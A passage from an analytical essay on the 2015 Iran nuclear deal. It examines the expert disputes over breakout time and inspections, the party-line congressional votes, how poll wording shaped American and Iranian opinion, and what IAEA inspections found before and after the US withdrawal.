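Some claims rested on secret or private evidence. Schumer wanted to keep and strengthen American sanctions and try diplomacy again. The success of that plan depended partly on what other governments would do. Zakaria's *An open letter to Senator Schumer* cited a meeting at which British and Russian envoys told senators that sanctions would "unravel" if Congress rejected the deal. Senators, unlike the public, could question the envoys, but the envoys represented governments that wanted the deal to survive.

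Schumer's main reason fits none of these three kinds. He wrote that people who expected Iran to moderate should approve the agreement and others should oppose it. Zakaria found this illogical, because a hostile Iran would most need restraint. Schumer's reasoning works if sanctions relief would strengthen a hostile Iran more than the deal would restrain it, but no inspector could tell him whether it would. A member could therefore have accepted everything Moniz said about uranium traces and still voted as Schumer did.

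### Three months or a year?

Another dispute had begun before the negotiators finished. On 23 June, Alan Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas, wrote in *The New York Times* that the deal would give Iran a breakout time of about three months, not the year Obama had announced. Graham Allison and Gary Samore replied on 2 July in *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*, published by the Belfer Center.

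Their disagreement was narrower than it looked. In a later response, also published by the Belfer Center, Kuperman rejected the administration's three assumptions but agreed that breakout would take about a year if they were correct.

The administration assumed that Iran would use only the 5,060 centrifuges it could keep running, while Kuperman thought it would also use about 14,000 in storage. This could account for the whole difference between their estimates. If 5,060 centrifuges take 12 months, 19,060 identical ones take 12 × 5,060 ÷ 19,060, or about 3.2 months.

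But Iran could not have run all the stored machines from the first day. Allison and Samore expected reassembly and repairs to take weeks or even months. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* agreed with Kuperman that Iran would use the machines, but said it would take considerable time to install and balance them. Using invented rates, if Iran brought them back evenly over six months, it would have enough material after about 5.4 months. If it brought them back evenly over a year, that would take a little under seven months.

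By this rough calculation, breakout would take more than three months but probably less than a year. Allison and Samore also argued that the IAEA would catch Iran immediately, because the machines would be in monitored storage. If so, governments would have most of the breakout time to respond, though not necessarily a full year.

The second disagreement was over solid uranium, which Kuperman thought Iran could keep in large amounts and turn back into gas within weeks. Allison and Samore answered that Moniz had ruled this out in April. Business Insider's *There's another huge potential problem with the coming Iran deal* reported that Albright also thought Iran could reconvert its 20% uranium fast enough for it to count, and that the administration had not made clear how it reached its estimate. Paragraph 7 of the final text settled the matter on 14 July by applying the 300 kg limit to other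 chemical forms of uranium as well.

Kuperman argued that a bomb might need only 29 pounds of weapon-grade uranium instead of the 59 that he said the administration assumed, which would roughly halve the time needed to produce it. Allison and Samore replied that a country's first bomb would probably need more uranium than one made by experts, and that no state would break out to make just one bomb. The International Crisis Group similarly said of breakout estimates in general that the time would double if Iran wanted one bomb to test and one to keep. Halving the material and doubling the number of bombs roughly cancel out, and both adjustments depend on more than physics.

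Kuperman was therefore wrong about the uranium stock and exaggerated the effect of the centrifuges, but he was right that "one year" depended on assumptions the public rarely heard. A member of Congress could have learned a lot by asking both sides what they assumed. Instead, according to the International Crisis Group, Congress gave disproportionate attention to the number of centrifuges.

### Tests for choosing between experts

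Philosophers have suggested how people might choose between experts whose work they cannot check. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), proposed looking at how the experts argue, how many other experts agree with them, what qualified people think of them, what interests they have and how often they have been right. Elizabeth Anderson, in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), also asked whether experts are honest and whether they answer criticism or keep repeating claims that others have refuted, which is a reason to trust them less.

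*Credentials* were a reason for members to give little weight to what most retired officers said about uranium traces, but they did not help much in choosing among the remaining experts. A member who decided to trust former inspectors and IAEA officials would still have heard conflicting advice from Heinonen, Rauf and Albright.

*Interests* made almost every expert a little less credible. Moniz had negotiated the terms, Einhorn had worked on earlier talks, and the Arms Control Association was campaigning for the deal. Statements that went against a person's interests were more informative. Samore was president of United Against Nuclear Iran, which campaigned against the deal, and he gave up the post in August because he had decided to support it. Albright's list of things Iran could hide was also more credible because he was neutral and wasn't using it to argue for a vote either way.

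Experts' *past record* should have been a strong test, but nobody could measure it well because inspectors' failures may never come to light. Obama instead linked the deal's critics to those who had argued for war in Iraq. Foreign Policy's *What the President Got Wrong in His Defense of the Iran Deal* (2015) complained that he was treating opponents as partisans and warmongers. The critics' judgement on Iraq was a fair reason to doubt their views on war, but it was irrelevant to whether three weeks was long enough to remove a ventilation system.

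Congress held its last important vote on 17 September. Days later, it came out that Rauf and Shea had been wrong about who would be in the room at Parchin. Members could have used this evidence about the experts' records before they voted.

*Agreement among experts* favoured the deal, at least among specialists who signed letters. But Goldman warned that extra believers add little support for a claim if they only repeat someone else. Korb (2015), in *Trust European allies on Iran*, observed that Schumer was repeating points that critics had continuously made. Zakaria's answer on the 24 days was also a quotation from Lewis. In each case, a member of Congress would have heard the same argument from two sources.

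Foreign Affairs' *Brain Trust* (2015) asked a panel of experts whether Congress should approve the deal and how confident they were. Richard Betts of Columbia University agreed that it should, with a confidence level of 7, as did Daniel Byman of Georgetown, with 8. This method was better than a letter because experts who disagreed could say so in the same poll, although the result still depended on whom the editors invited.

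*Response to criticism* was probably the most useful test, and members could apply it without knowing any physics. When Allison and Samore challenged Kuperman, he replied and identified the assumptions on which they differed. By contrast, the officers who opposed the deal were still writing in late August, six weeks after the text came out, that inspectors could not enter military sites. This test also has limits, because a busy member needs staff to follow the exchange and some officials can't answer freely. Amano, for example, could not discuss the Parchin terms.

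Members could also check an expert's claims about the text, and treat the result as limited evidence of how careful the expert was elsewhere. The 29 scientists misdescribed the investigation of Iran's past, but a physicist who misreads a legal document may still be right about uranium.

### How Congress voted

The Senate voted on 10 September on whether to end debate on the resolution of disapproval. The House voted the next day on a bill to approve the deal. House Republican leaders had brought up the bill expecting it to fail.

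| Vote | Republicans | Democrats and allied independents |
|---|---|---|
| Senate: end debate on disapproval | 54 yes, 0 no | 4 yes, 42 no |
| House: approve the deal | 0 yes, 244 no, 1 "present" | 162 yes, 25 no |

The Senate motion received 58 of the 60 votes it needed. Two more attempts, on 15 and 17 September, also failed. The House rejected the approval bill by 269 votes to 162, but the vote had no legal effect on sanctions relief.

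If a vote to end debate counts as opposition, all 298 Republicans who took a side opposed the deal despite the specialists' case for it, and 204 of the 233 Democrats and independents supported the deal. A person who knew only each member's party could have predicted 502 of the 531 votes.

Members may have chosen experts who matched their own views of Iran, Obama and sanctions, which also differed by party, rather than simply obeying their parties. Kai Oppermann and Alexander Spencer, in *Narrating Success and Failure* (2018), studied the congressional debates as competing stories about whether the deal was a success or a failure, examining how speakers described the setting, portrayed the people involved and connected events into a plot. An expert's finding could fit either story. Heinonen's account of Kalaye Electric, for example, could illustrate Iran's cunning or its inability to hide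 uranium. Speeches can show how members justified their positions, but not what changed their minds.

The dissenting Democrats are the best evidence against a purely partisan explanation. The Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, August 11* recorded that Kirsten Gillibrand had come out for the deal and Schumer against it. Party and state can't explain their disagreement, because both were Democratic senators from New York.

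Members who broke with their party were not necessarily acting on technical evidence. PBS's *Democratic Sen. Chuck Schumer will oppose Iran nuclear deal* noted that the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC strongly opposed the agreement and that opponents had aimed campaign-style advertisements at Schumer. Several other Jewish Democrats, including Steve Israel, Nita Lowey and Ted Deutch, also opposed the deal, though Sander Levin supported it. Schumer denied that party or politics had influenced him, according to The Forward's *Senator Chuck Schumer to Announce Opposition to Iran Deal*. His statement gives that denial some support, because it makes a real argument and concedes a point to the other side, but it also shows that inspections were not his main reason.

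Technical reassurance may have mattered most to Democrats who wanted to support Obama but needed a defensible reason. If two of the 42 senators who blocked the resolution had switched, opponents would have had the 60 votes they needed, though Obama could still have vetoed it. Moniz may have helped to hold the 42 together, since Warren named him among the people who had briefed her. Nobody can tell from the votes whether she or any other senator would have decided differently without him.

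Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argue in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) that a president with a dovish reputation has to make more concessions than a hawkish one to the legislators whose support he needs for an arms control agreement. When a known hawk endorses an agreement with an adversary, people have more reason to think it is safe. This offers one reason why a president like Obama would struggle to win over the other party. On this view, Moniz could vouch for the physics, but a respected Republican hawk would have been more persuasive about the deal as a whole.

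Obama did not have to win over Republicans, because he could keep the deal alive with Democratic votes alone. This may have hurt the deal later. *Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019) argues that the administration's effort to "freeze Congress out" helped lead to the deal's collapse. No Republican in Congress had voted for the agreement when a Republican president withdrew from it in May 2018.

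## What did the public think, and did a briefing change it?

In the summer of 2015, fewer than half of Americans were confident that anyone could monitor Iran's compliance with the deal. Many had no settled opinion of the deal, and support ranged from 17% to 56% depending on how pollsters worded the question.

In August the University of Maryland gave 702 registered voters a briefing and the main arguments on each side. Of these voters, 79% found the complaint about the 24-day delay convincing, yet 55% ultimately recommended that Congress approve the deal. The study can't show whether the briefing changed anyone's mind, because the researchers did not ask for opinions beforehand.

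Iranians liked the deal much more than Americans did, but most of them wrongly believed that it kept inspectors out of military sites altogether.

### Confidence in the monitors

Between 14 and 20 July, the Pew Research Center asked 2,002 adults how much confidence they had in "the U.S. and international agencies' ability to monitor Iran's compliance". Among the 79% who had heard of the deal, 45% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence and 54% had little or none, according to Pew's *Iran Nuclear Agreement Meets With Public Skepticism* (2015).

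Pew repeated the question on 3–7 September with 1,004 adults, and 42% were confident. That figure includes people who had never heard of the deal, so it should be compared with the July figure for all adults, which was 46% according to Pew Research Center's *Support for Iran Nuclear Agreement Falls* (2015). The four-point fall could be due to chance, given the surveys' margins of error (2.5 and 3.6 points).

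Over the same weeks, approval of the deal fell from 33% to 21% of all adults. Disapproval rose only from 45% to 49%, while the share with no opinion grew from 22% to 30%. Confidence in the monitors hardly changed, so doubts about inspections probably explain little of the fall in approval.

The July figures also suggest that many people were not judging the deal's terms. Confidence was 45% among those who had heard of the deal and 46% among everybody, so roughly half of those who had heard nothing about it must have been confident too. Presumably they trusted their government or international bodies in general. Pew asked about both in one question, so a person who trusted American satellites but not the IAEA could not say so.

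Confidence in the monitoring varied with party and with opinion of the deal. Among people who had heard of the deal, 69% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans were confident, as were 75% of those who approved of it and 21% of those who disapproved. Some people may have approved because they trusted the inspectors, and others may have trusted the inspectors because they liked the deal. About one in ten of those who had heard of the deal trusted the monitoring but disapproved of the deal, and another one in ten approved without much trust in the monitoring.

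Democrats and Republicans disagreed about the deal even when they had heard a lot about it. In September, 76% of Democrats who had heard a lot approved, and 90% of Republicans who had heard a lot disapproved.

### How the question changed the answer

The Iran Primer (2015) compiled the main American polls with their wording. The table shows some of them alongside Pew's, with figures in percent.

| Poll | Sample | What the question mentioned about inspections | For | Against | Unsure |
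|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 14–16 July | 1,000 | Nothing | 43 | 30 | 26 |
| Pew Research Center, 14–20 July | 2,002 adults | Nothing | 33 | 45 | 22 |
| Washington Post–ABC, 16–19 July | 1,002 | Inspectors would monitor Iran's facilities | 56 | 37 | 7 |
| Public Policy Polling, 23–24 July | 730 registered voters | The IAEA would monitor Iran's facilities | 54 | 38 | 8 |
| Quinnipiac, 20–25 August | 1,563 voters | Nothing | 25 | 55 | 20 |
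| Pew Research Center, 3–7 September | 1,004 adults | Nothing | 21 | 49 | 30 |
| CNN, 4–8 September | 1,012 | Nothing | 47 | 49 | 4 |

The deal had majority support only in the two polls that mentioned inspectors. Both questions also said that sanctions would return if Iran broke the agreement, so the mention of inspectors may not fully explain the support. Public Policy Polling conducted one of the two polls for Americans United for Change, a campaign group. Polls also disagreed on the trend. Pew found that support fell by 12 points between July and September, while CNN, asking the same question each time, found that it rose from 44% to 47%.

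Comparing polls by different companies is a risky way to judge the effect of wording, since the companies also differ in whom they reach and how hard they press people for an answer. Three pollsters ran better tests by trying two wordings in the same survey.

A CNN poll on 13–16 August asked about the deal in two ways. It asked half of its sample, 500 people, about an agreement that would ease some sanctions and in exchange require Iran to accept "major restrictions" and "greater international inspection". They favoured it by 50% to 46%. It asked the other 501, without describing any terms, whether Congress should approve the agreement that the United States had reached. Of these, 41% wanted Congress to approve it and 56% wanted it rejected.

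A nine-point gap is more than chance would usually produce in samples of this size, but CNN had changed more than the description. The first group judged a type of agreement and the second the actual one. A person could consistently like the idea of limits with inspections and think Obama had negotiated them badly.

The Washington Post and ABC ran a closer comparison in September. People supported the deal by 51% to 41% when the question described its terms. On a simpler version of the same question, the split was 45% to 44%, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Poll* (2015), a report on a conservative news site. A sentence or two about inspectors and sanctions seems to have raised support by about six points.

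The largest effect came from a survey that iMediaEthics (2015), a site that monitors journalism, ran on 6–9 August. It asked 481 adults whether Congress should support or oppose the agreement, "or are you unsure?" Of these, 17% chose support, 24% chose opposition and 57% were unsure. Another 519 adults heard the Post–ABC description and got no "unsure" option. In that group, 44% chose support, 40% chose opposition and 14% did not choose. The description and the missing option could each have contributed to the difference, and the survey can't separate their effects.

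Much of the extra support was weak. Half the supporters in the second group would not have been upset if Congress had rejected the deal, while most opponents would have been upset if Congress had backed it. The first group also picked the deal's purpose from a short list. A quarter correctly answered that it was meant to prevent Iran from getting any nuclear weapons, 11% thought it allowed Iran to make a limited number of them, and about half were unsure.

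iMediaEthics' *Three of four Americans don't know what Iran nuclear deal is all* argued that polls without an "unsure" option create an illusion of public opinion. This is a fair criticism of headlines about what Americans thought. Monmouth University (2015) found that 41% weren't sure what Congress should do, while 27% were for approval and 32% against. But people without a prior opinion may still answer sensibly once someone tells them the terms, in which case the accuracy of the description matters a great deal.

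National Review's *Some Friendly Wording for the Iran Deal on the Washington Post’s Poll* complained that the Post–ABC description emphasised the appealing parts of the deal and left out the billions of dollars in assets that Iran would recover. The description also left out the dispute about verification. The statement "International inspectors would monitor Iran's facilities" was accurate, and a reader could check it against the deal's text, but experts disagreed mainly about sites that Iran had not declared. People who supported the deal based on this description had no reason to think about those sites.

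Even so, the description did not make people confident. In the July Post–ABC poll, 56% supported the deal, but 64% were not confident that it would prevent Iran from developing nuclear weapons, so at least a fifth of the sample held both views. They may have thought an imperfect agreement was better than none, a possibility the Maryland researchers tested next.

### A briefing and twenty arguments

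The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation and its Center for International and Security Studies (CISSM) ran what they called a policymaking simulation on 17–20 August. The idea was to put ordinary voters in the position of a member of Congress. Nielsen Scarborough, a polling company, recruited 702 registered voters from a larger national panel, and the margin of error was 3.7 points. CISSM's *Assessing the Iran Deal* (2015) describes the method and results, and the Program for Public Consultation's *Assessing the Iran Deal* (2015) gives the full questionnaire. Each person went through these steps:

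1. They read a briefing on the history of the dispute and the main terms of the deal. It explained that inspectors could visit any site, including military bases, where they had evidence of suspicious activity, and that an appeal by Iran could take no more than 24 days.
2. They rated two outcomes, Congress approving the deal and Congress not approving it, from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable).
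3. They read seven criticisms of the deal, each followed by a rebuttal, and judged how convincing each text was.
4. They considered three alternatives to the deal, with an argument for and an argument against each one, and judged how likely the alternatives were to succeed.
5. They rated the two outcomes again.
6. They recommended that Congress approve the deal or not. Those who opposed approval then chose among the three alternatives or could change their minds and accept the deal.

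The next table gives the percentage who found each argument very or somewhat convincing.

| Issue | Argument against the deal | Argument for the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Making any deal with Iran | 69 | 63 |
| Whether the deal makes an Iranian bomb more likely | 68 | 56 |
| Whether the US could have got better terms | 54 | 55 |
| Letting Iran enrich uranium at all | 68 | 61 |
| The 24-day delay | 79 | 53 |
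| Limits that expire after 10–15 years | 72 | 51 |
| About $100 billion in released assets | 76 | 51 |
| Alternative: more sanctions | 63 | 62 |
| Alternative: renegotiation | 59 | 67 |
| Alternative: military threats | 46 | 72 |

The criticism of the 24-day delay convinced more people than any other text in the study, including 89% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats. Panellists read that inspectors would not have "anytime/anywhere" access, that Iran could ask for hearings, and that it might hide illegal work during the delay. The rebuttal was that satellites and other sources would monitor the site in the meantime, and that Iran could not remove all signs of nuclear activity. This rebuttal convinced 71% of Democrats but only 34% of Republicans.

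On the first vote, 52% of the panel recommended approving the deal and 47% opposed it. When the opponents saw the alternatives listed beside the deal, 3% of the panel switched, which raised approval to 55%. In the final count, 72% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 33% of Republicans supported approval. More sanctions were the choice of 23% of the panel, while 14% wanted to renegotiate and 7% chose military threats.

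### Accepting the criticism and the deal

Panellists could find both a criticism and its rebuttal convincing. If 79% found the criticism of the delay convincing and 53% found the rebuttal convincing, at least 32% must have found both convincing, because the two figures add to 132%. Among Democrats the minimum was 42%. Finding both convincing is reasonable, because the two arguments are true of different kinds of work.

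Since 79% of the whole panel found the criticism convincing and 55% recommended approving the deal, at least 34% must have done both.

They could do so because a flaw in an agreement is a reason to reject it only if something better is available, and the panel was pessimistic about that. On the panel, 79% thought Iran was unlikely to return to talks and make more concessions, with almost no difference between the parties. A 54% majority doubted that the other powers would reopen the negotiations, and 81% thought military threats would fail. The panel was more optimistic about sanctions, with 59% expecting most countries to stop doing business with Iran if Washington threatened them. More sanctions was also the most popular alternative.

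The ratings fit this explanation. After the briefing, the panel rated approving the deal 5.1 on average and rejecting it 5.6. By the end, approval had risen to 5.3 and rejection had dropped to 5.1. The panel went from slightly preferring rejection to slightly preferring the deal, mostly because rejection had become less attractive. But the researchers took no ratings between the criticisms and the alternatives, so it isn't certain that the alternatives caused the change.

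A voter could therefore recommend the deal without believing that the inspections met the critics' standard. The 55% who recommended it were comparing the whole deal with three other policies, so the figure does not show that the public endorsed the 24-day procedure.

### What the simulation could not show

The panel gave its first ratings after the briefing, so nobody knows what its members thought beforehand or whether the briefing changed their views. The small changes in the ratings came later, while members were reading the arguments.

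Other polls are a poor substitute for that missing measurement. In the same month, Quinnipiac found only 25% support among voters, 30 points below Maryland's result, but the gap may reflect the wording of the questions rather than the briefing. The simulation's final question again described the deal as one that limits enrichment and "requires it to accept intrusive inspections", and did not mention the 24 days or the expiry dates. The Post and ABC gave people only a short description of that kind and found 56% support in July and 51% in September, about the same as Maryland found after a long briefing and twenty arguments.

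A comparison group of another 700 voters who answered the final question without reading anything would have shown how much of the 55% came from the wording alone.

In all ten pairs of arguments, panellists read the pro-deal text second, so its answer was fresh in their minds. This did not guarantee success, as the weak rebuttal on the 24 days shows, and going first may have helped the critics by letting them define the problem. The researchers could have measured the effect of the order by reversing it for half of the panel.

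The last step was also uneven because only people who opposed approval were asked to reconsider. The researchers reasoned that anyone who rejects the deal ought to say what should replace it, but the extra step could only raise approval. Approval was 52% in the first vote, within the margin of error of an even split, and 55% after the extra step, just outside it.

As evidence that Iran could not clean up a site, panellists read that Geiger counters can detect whether significant nuclear material was in an area "at any time in the previous several months". This is misleading, because a Geiger counter registers only the radiation around it at the moment, and material that has been removed no longer contributes. The IAEA relies on swipe samples instead, because its laboratories can find traces that a Geiger counter would miss. In a nanogram of natural uranium, only one atom decays about every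 11 hours, while background radiation triggers a Geiger counter more than once within seconds.

The criticism was more accurate on this point. Its claim that some illegal activities could be detected and others could not was close to what most specialists thought. The rebuttal did not distinguish work with uranium from work without it.

According to CISSM, congressional staff and other experts had checked the material for accuracy and balance, but they missed the mistake about Geiger counters. Most of the panel could not have spotted it either. With a briefing, voters don't have to choose between Moniz and his critics, but they do have to trust whoever wrote and checked it. We can't know how a correct rebuttal would have done, because laboratory analysis of particles might have impressed some people more than Geiger counters did and been harder for others to believe.

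The panel also judged the inspections from a questionnaire that did not mention the secret arrangement for Parchin. The Associated Press reported the arrangement on 19 August, while the survey was under way.

The headline of the university's announcement, *Study finds that after weighing options, a majority of Americans approve Iran* (2015), overstated these results. The panel showed what a sample of voters recommended after a particular process that few other Americans had gone through. The announcement appeared on 3 September, the day Pew began the survey in which 21% of Americans approved of the deal.

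### Before the parties took sides

The university's earlier surveys found Republicans and Democrats closer together. The first, in July 2014, found no significant difference between them. In February 2015, the university again asked Americans whether they preferred a deal with limited enrichment and more intrusive inspections or ending the talks to increase sanctions. The deal was preferred by 61% overall, including 61% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats (University of Maryland, 2015).

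| Share recommending a deal | February 2015 | August 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 61% | 33% |
| Independents | 54% | 61% |
| Democrats | 66% | 72% |

The gap between the parties grew from five points to 39, almost entirely because Republican opinion changed. A likely explanation is that Republican leaders had spent the summer attacking the agreement. If so, many voters had relied on people they trusted instead of judging the terms themselves.

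But the surveys asked about different things. The earlier panels considered the outline of a possible deal, while the August panel considered a finished one, with specific terms that people could not have judged in 2014. A Republican who liked the outline could have disliked the wait of up to 24 days for access to suspect sites, or the expiry dates. The August simulation also focused on the terms that members of Congress had criticised most, and offered three alternatives instead of one. To separate the effect of party leaders from the effect of the terms, the researchers would have had to describe the same terms at both dates, ideally telling only half of the sample which politicians supported them.

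In July the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 37 points in Pew's survey, which did not describe the deal's terms, and 28 points in the Post–ABC survey, which did. Only 13% of Republicans approved of the deal in Pew's survey, compared with 41% in the Post–ABC survey. People may rely on their party when they know little about an agreement, and somewhat less when they have other information.

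### What Iranians thought they had accepted

Maryland's researchers surveyed both Americans, who were deciding whether to trust the inspections, and Iranians, who had to accept them.

A first poll surveyed 1,037 Iranians in July 2014, a year before the deal. According to PRWeb, 57% would accept a temporary 5% limit on enrichment, but 70% rejected dismantling about half of Iran's centrifuges and 75% rejected limits on nuclear research. CISSM (2015) reported that in May 2015, 57% supported a deal that included more extensive IAEA inspections, so the public was not hostile to inspectors as such.

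According to CISSM's *Iranian Public Opinion on the Nuclear Negotiations*, one of Iran's stated limits during the talks was that it was unacceptable to open "non-nuclear military and security installations to Iran-specific inspections". The words "Iran-specific" left some room for compromise, because the Additional Protocol applies in many countries and Iran could describe a visit under it as ordinary. But Section Q of the deal was written for Iran alone, and it did not exempt military bases.

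*Iranian Public Opinion on the Nuclear Agreement* (Mohseni, Gallagher and Ramsay, 2015) reported what Iranians believed after the deal became public. Interviewers in Toronto telephoned 1,000 people in Iran between 8 and 18 August. Of these, 76% approved of the deal and 20% disapproved. The next table shows how approval varied with people's beliefs about military sites.

| Belief about IAEA inspections of military sites | Share who held it | Approval of the deal among them |
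|---|---|---|
| Not allowed under any conditions | 61% | 92% |
| Allowed under certain conditions (correct) | 25% | 51% |
| Allowed whenever the IAEA thinks it necessary | 7% | 39% |

Nearly three quarters of the deal's supporters (56 of the 76 percentage points of approval) wrongly thought inspectors could never enter a military site. If everyone had known the terms and approved at the same rate as those who knew them, support would have been about 51%.

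That estimate assumes that the mistaken belief caused the support. The support may partly have caused the belief, if people who liked the deal assumed that its terms were good. Supporters of President Hassan Rouhani, whose government had negotiated the deal, were more often wrong about military sites than people who wanted his critics to win the next parliamentary elections (68% against 42%). His critics had more reason to look for and talk about unwelcome concessions.

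The same pattern appeared with other terms. Most Iranians believed that the United States would eventually lift all its sanctions, although it had promised to lift only some. Only 16% knew that sanctions relief would wait until Iran had verifiably completed most of its commitments, and of those only 30% approved. People who followed BBC or Voice of America news were more likely than others to expect all American sanctions to end, which Mohseni and colleagues thought might reflect the optimism of people who choose foreign news.

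The poll reached only homes with landline telephones, and some Iranians may have been careful about what they told a stranger calling from abroad. Repeating the official line on military sites would have been a safe answer. But people who repeated it out of caution would be no better prepared for inspectors asking to enter a base than people who believed it.

The American and Iranian publics therefore had opposite worries about the disputed clause. American supporters had to show that it gave inspectors enough access, while Iranian officials who had ruled out visits to military sites had little reason to explain how much it gave. Each public mostly heard from its own politicians. In August 2015, 79% of the Maryland panel saw merit in the complaint that Iran could delay inspectors at a military site for 24 days, while 61% of Iranians thought inspectors could not enter such sites at all.

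### What polls can show about legitimacy

Iran shows that a deal can be far more popular than it is legitimate. Three quarters of the public approved of the deal, but most of those who approved had a false belief about one of its most sensitive terms, and a false belief is not a good reason to accept an agreement. An Iranian politician who opposed the inspections could fairly have said that the public had never agreed to them.

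On a question about legitimacy, such surveys are most useful for exposing some of people's bad reasons, though they can't prove that the other reasons are good. The American wording tests are useful in the same way. When a sentence about inspectors moves support by six points or more, some of that support does not rest on a settled view of the inspections.

Low confidence is just as hard to interpret. The 54% of informed Americans who doubted the monitoring in July were no better at judging uranium particles than the 45% who trusted it, and their doubt is not evidence that the inspections were weak. Pew also asked people how much confidence they had, but not why. Someone who trusted the monitors because former inspectors and critics had examined the arrangements, a fairly good reason, would have given the same answer as someone who trusted them because Obama was a Democrat, a poor one.

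The Maryland simulation came closer to measuring reasoned acceptance, because its panel at least heard the main objections before deciding. A stronger version would ask for opinions before and after the briefing, vary the order of the arguments, and give some people a corrected account of the science to see whether it changed their opinions. It would also need many more people, because reliably detecting a five-point difference between two groups takes almost 1,600 people in each, and the Maryland simulation had 702 in all.

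## Did the inspection record after 2015 settle the argument?

The inspection record settled part of the argument. While the United States stayed in the deal, the IAEA repeatedly found that Iran was within the main limits, and no public evidence has since emerged of a secret enrichment plant from those years. But the United States left in May 2018, less than 28 months after sanctions relief began, and some of the terms people had argued about in 2015 were never tested. Inspectors then lost access in stages, and by December 2026 they did not know where Iran's near-weapon-grade uranium was.

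### What the IAEA found while the deal was in force

David Cortright, who supports the deal, writes in *Assessing The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action Iran Deal* that Iran put more than 13,000 centrifuges into monitored storage and shipped out over 11 tons of low-enriched uranium, 98% of its stock. He counts more than a dozen IAEA reports between 2016 and 2018 and finds no substantive violation in any of them. The IAEA report issued just after the American withdrawal put Iran's enriched uranium at 123.9 kg.

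He compares that figure with the 300 kg limit, which makes Iran's margin look bigger than it was. The IAEA's figure counts only uranium, and the limit allows 203 kg of uranium, so Iran was at roughly 60% of the limit.

Iran did exceed one limit twice in 2016, when its stock of heavy water passed 130 tonnes. Each excess was less than a tonne, and Iran sent the surplus abroad. President Trump cited this in October 2017 when he accused Iran of "multiple violations". The excesses were trivial, and when his defence secretary, James Mattis, was asked that month whether Iran was complying, he answered, "I believe fundamentally they are."

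Dan Coats attacked the inspection terms as a senator in 2015. But in May 2017, as director of national intelligence, he gave an annual threat assessment in which, as Cortright quotes it, he credited the deal with having "enhanced the transparency of Iran's nuclear activities" and lengthened breakout time to about a year.

The finding that Iran complied meant only that inspectors had confirmed the deal's limits at the places they knew about. In the same reports, the IAEA noted that it was still evaluating whether Iran had undeclared nuclear material. In June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because Iran had not cooperated over undeclared material since 2019. That agreement is separate from the JCPOA, so Iran could break it while staying within the deal's limits.

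The first reports after January 2016 were also much less detailed than those before the deal. They confirmed that Iran's uranium stock was under its limit without giving the amount, and left out much of the detail about centrifuges. David Albright's institute and Olli Heinonen complained that outsiders could no longer check the IAEA's conclusions. Yukiya Amano, the agency's director general, replied that the Security Council had ended the resolutions he used to report under, and that the new one gave him a different task. That explains why he was able to publish less, but doesn't show that he had to. By 2018 the reports gave the stock to the nearest 100 grams, apparently without harming the inspections.

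### Did anyone use the 24-day procedure?

No public record shows that an Iranian refusal of access ever went to a vote in the Joint Commission. The commission worked in confidence, so the lack of a record does not quite prove that none did. But the Trump administration sat on the commission until May 2018 and was looking for reasons to leave the deal, so it would very likely have publicized such a vote.

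Inspectors visited undeclared places under the Additional Protocol. Amano stated in 2017 that the agency had "had access to all locations it needed to visit". He did not list them, so the public couldn't tell whether any were military bases. An agency that avoided awkward requests could make the same claim. Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the UN, travelled to Vienna that August to press him about military sites, but Section Q did not let the agency visit a base just to reassure Washington.

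The closest thing to a test of Section Q came in 2020, when Iran kept inspectors out of two undeclared sites for seven months. The IAEA relied on the Additional Protocol instead and took the dispute to its own board. Section Q would have been less useful by then anyway, because without the United States the European members had four votes on the commission and needed Russia or China for the fifth. The critics were right that Iran would stall, but the episode doesn't show how Section Q would have worked with the United States still on the commission.

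### Why the United States left

Trump had campaigned against the deal. In October 2017 he declined to give Congress the certification that the 2015 review act required every 90 days. He argued that the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had given up, a ground that did not require him to show that Iran had broken a limit. In January 2018 he threatened to leave the deal unless European governments agreed to tougher terms.

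On 30 April 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, went on television to present files and discs that Israeli agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran. He said they proved that Iran had lied when it denied ever having a weapons programme. Most of the papers concerned work before 2004, which the IAEA had already outlined in its 2015 assessment. The papers added a lot of detail, but Netanyahu showed no evidence that Iran had exceeded the deal's limits.

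Trump announced the withdrawal eight days later and cited the Israeli documents. He also objected to the deal's expiry dates, Iran's missiles, its support for armed groups, and inspectors' lack of an unqualified right to enter military sites. He argued that Iran could get close to a bomb even if it complied fully, and did not rely on any breach the IAEA had reported.

So the archive gave Trump an argument for a decision he had been moving towards for months, but it was also relevant to inspections. Iran had not shown these papers to the IAEA in 2015, and the agency had closed its inquiry into past weapons work without them. Israeli intelligence, including the archive, later helped lead inspectors to some of the undeclared sites where they found uranium. A critic could correctly say that the inspectors had missed those sites until a spy service found them. A supporter could answer, also correctly,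 that the suspected work there predated the deal and that inspectors followed the leads once they had them.

The United States also lost its place in the enforcement process when it left the deal. When it tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, most members of the Security Council replied that a government outside the deal could not do so.

The best survey of informed opinion from before the US withdrawal found that most respondents opposed leaving the deal. The University of Maryland's programme gave 2,980 people the deal's main terms and arguments for and against withdrawing to seek a better one. Voice Of the People's *Most Americans Oppose Withdrawing from Iran Nuclear Deal* (2017) reports that majorities found the arguments on both sides convincing, but 69% thought Iran was unlikely to make more concessions. In the end, 64% wanted to continue "as long as Iran continues to comply", and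 34% preferred to withdraw and renegotiate. Support for staying was 86% among Democrats, 58% among independents and 40% among Republicans.

The researchers finished that survey in December 2016, 16 months before Israel displayed the archive, so it can't show what Americans thought in May 2018. They also asked about keeping a deal already in force, which may be easier to support than approving a new one. Still, the 64% supported the deal on a condition that, according to the IAEA, Iran was meeting when Trump withdrew.

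### How inspectors lost sight of the programme

Iran kept to the limits for another year, then openly exceeded them in response to American sanctions. On 1 July 2019 the IAEA measured 205 kg of enriched uranium, about 2 kg over the cap. The measurement was precise, but it did not test whether inspectors could detect cheating, because Iran had announced that it would exceed the cap.

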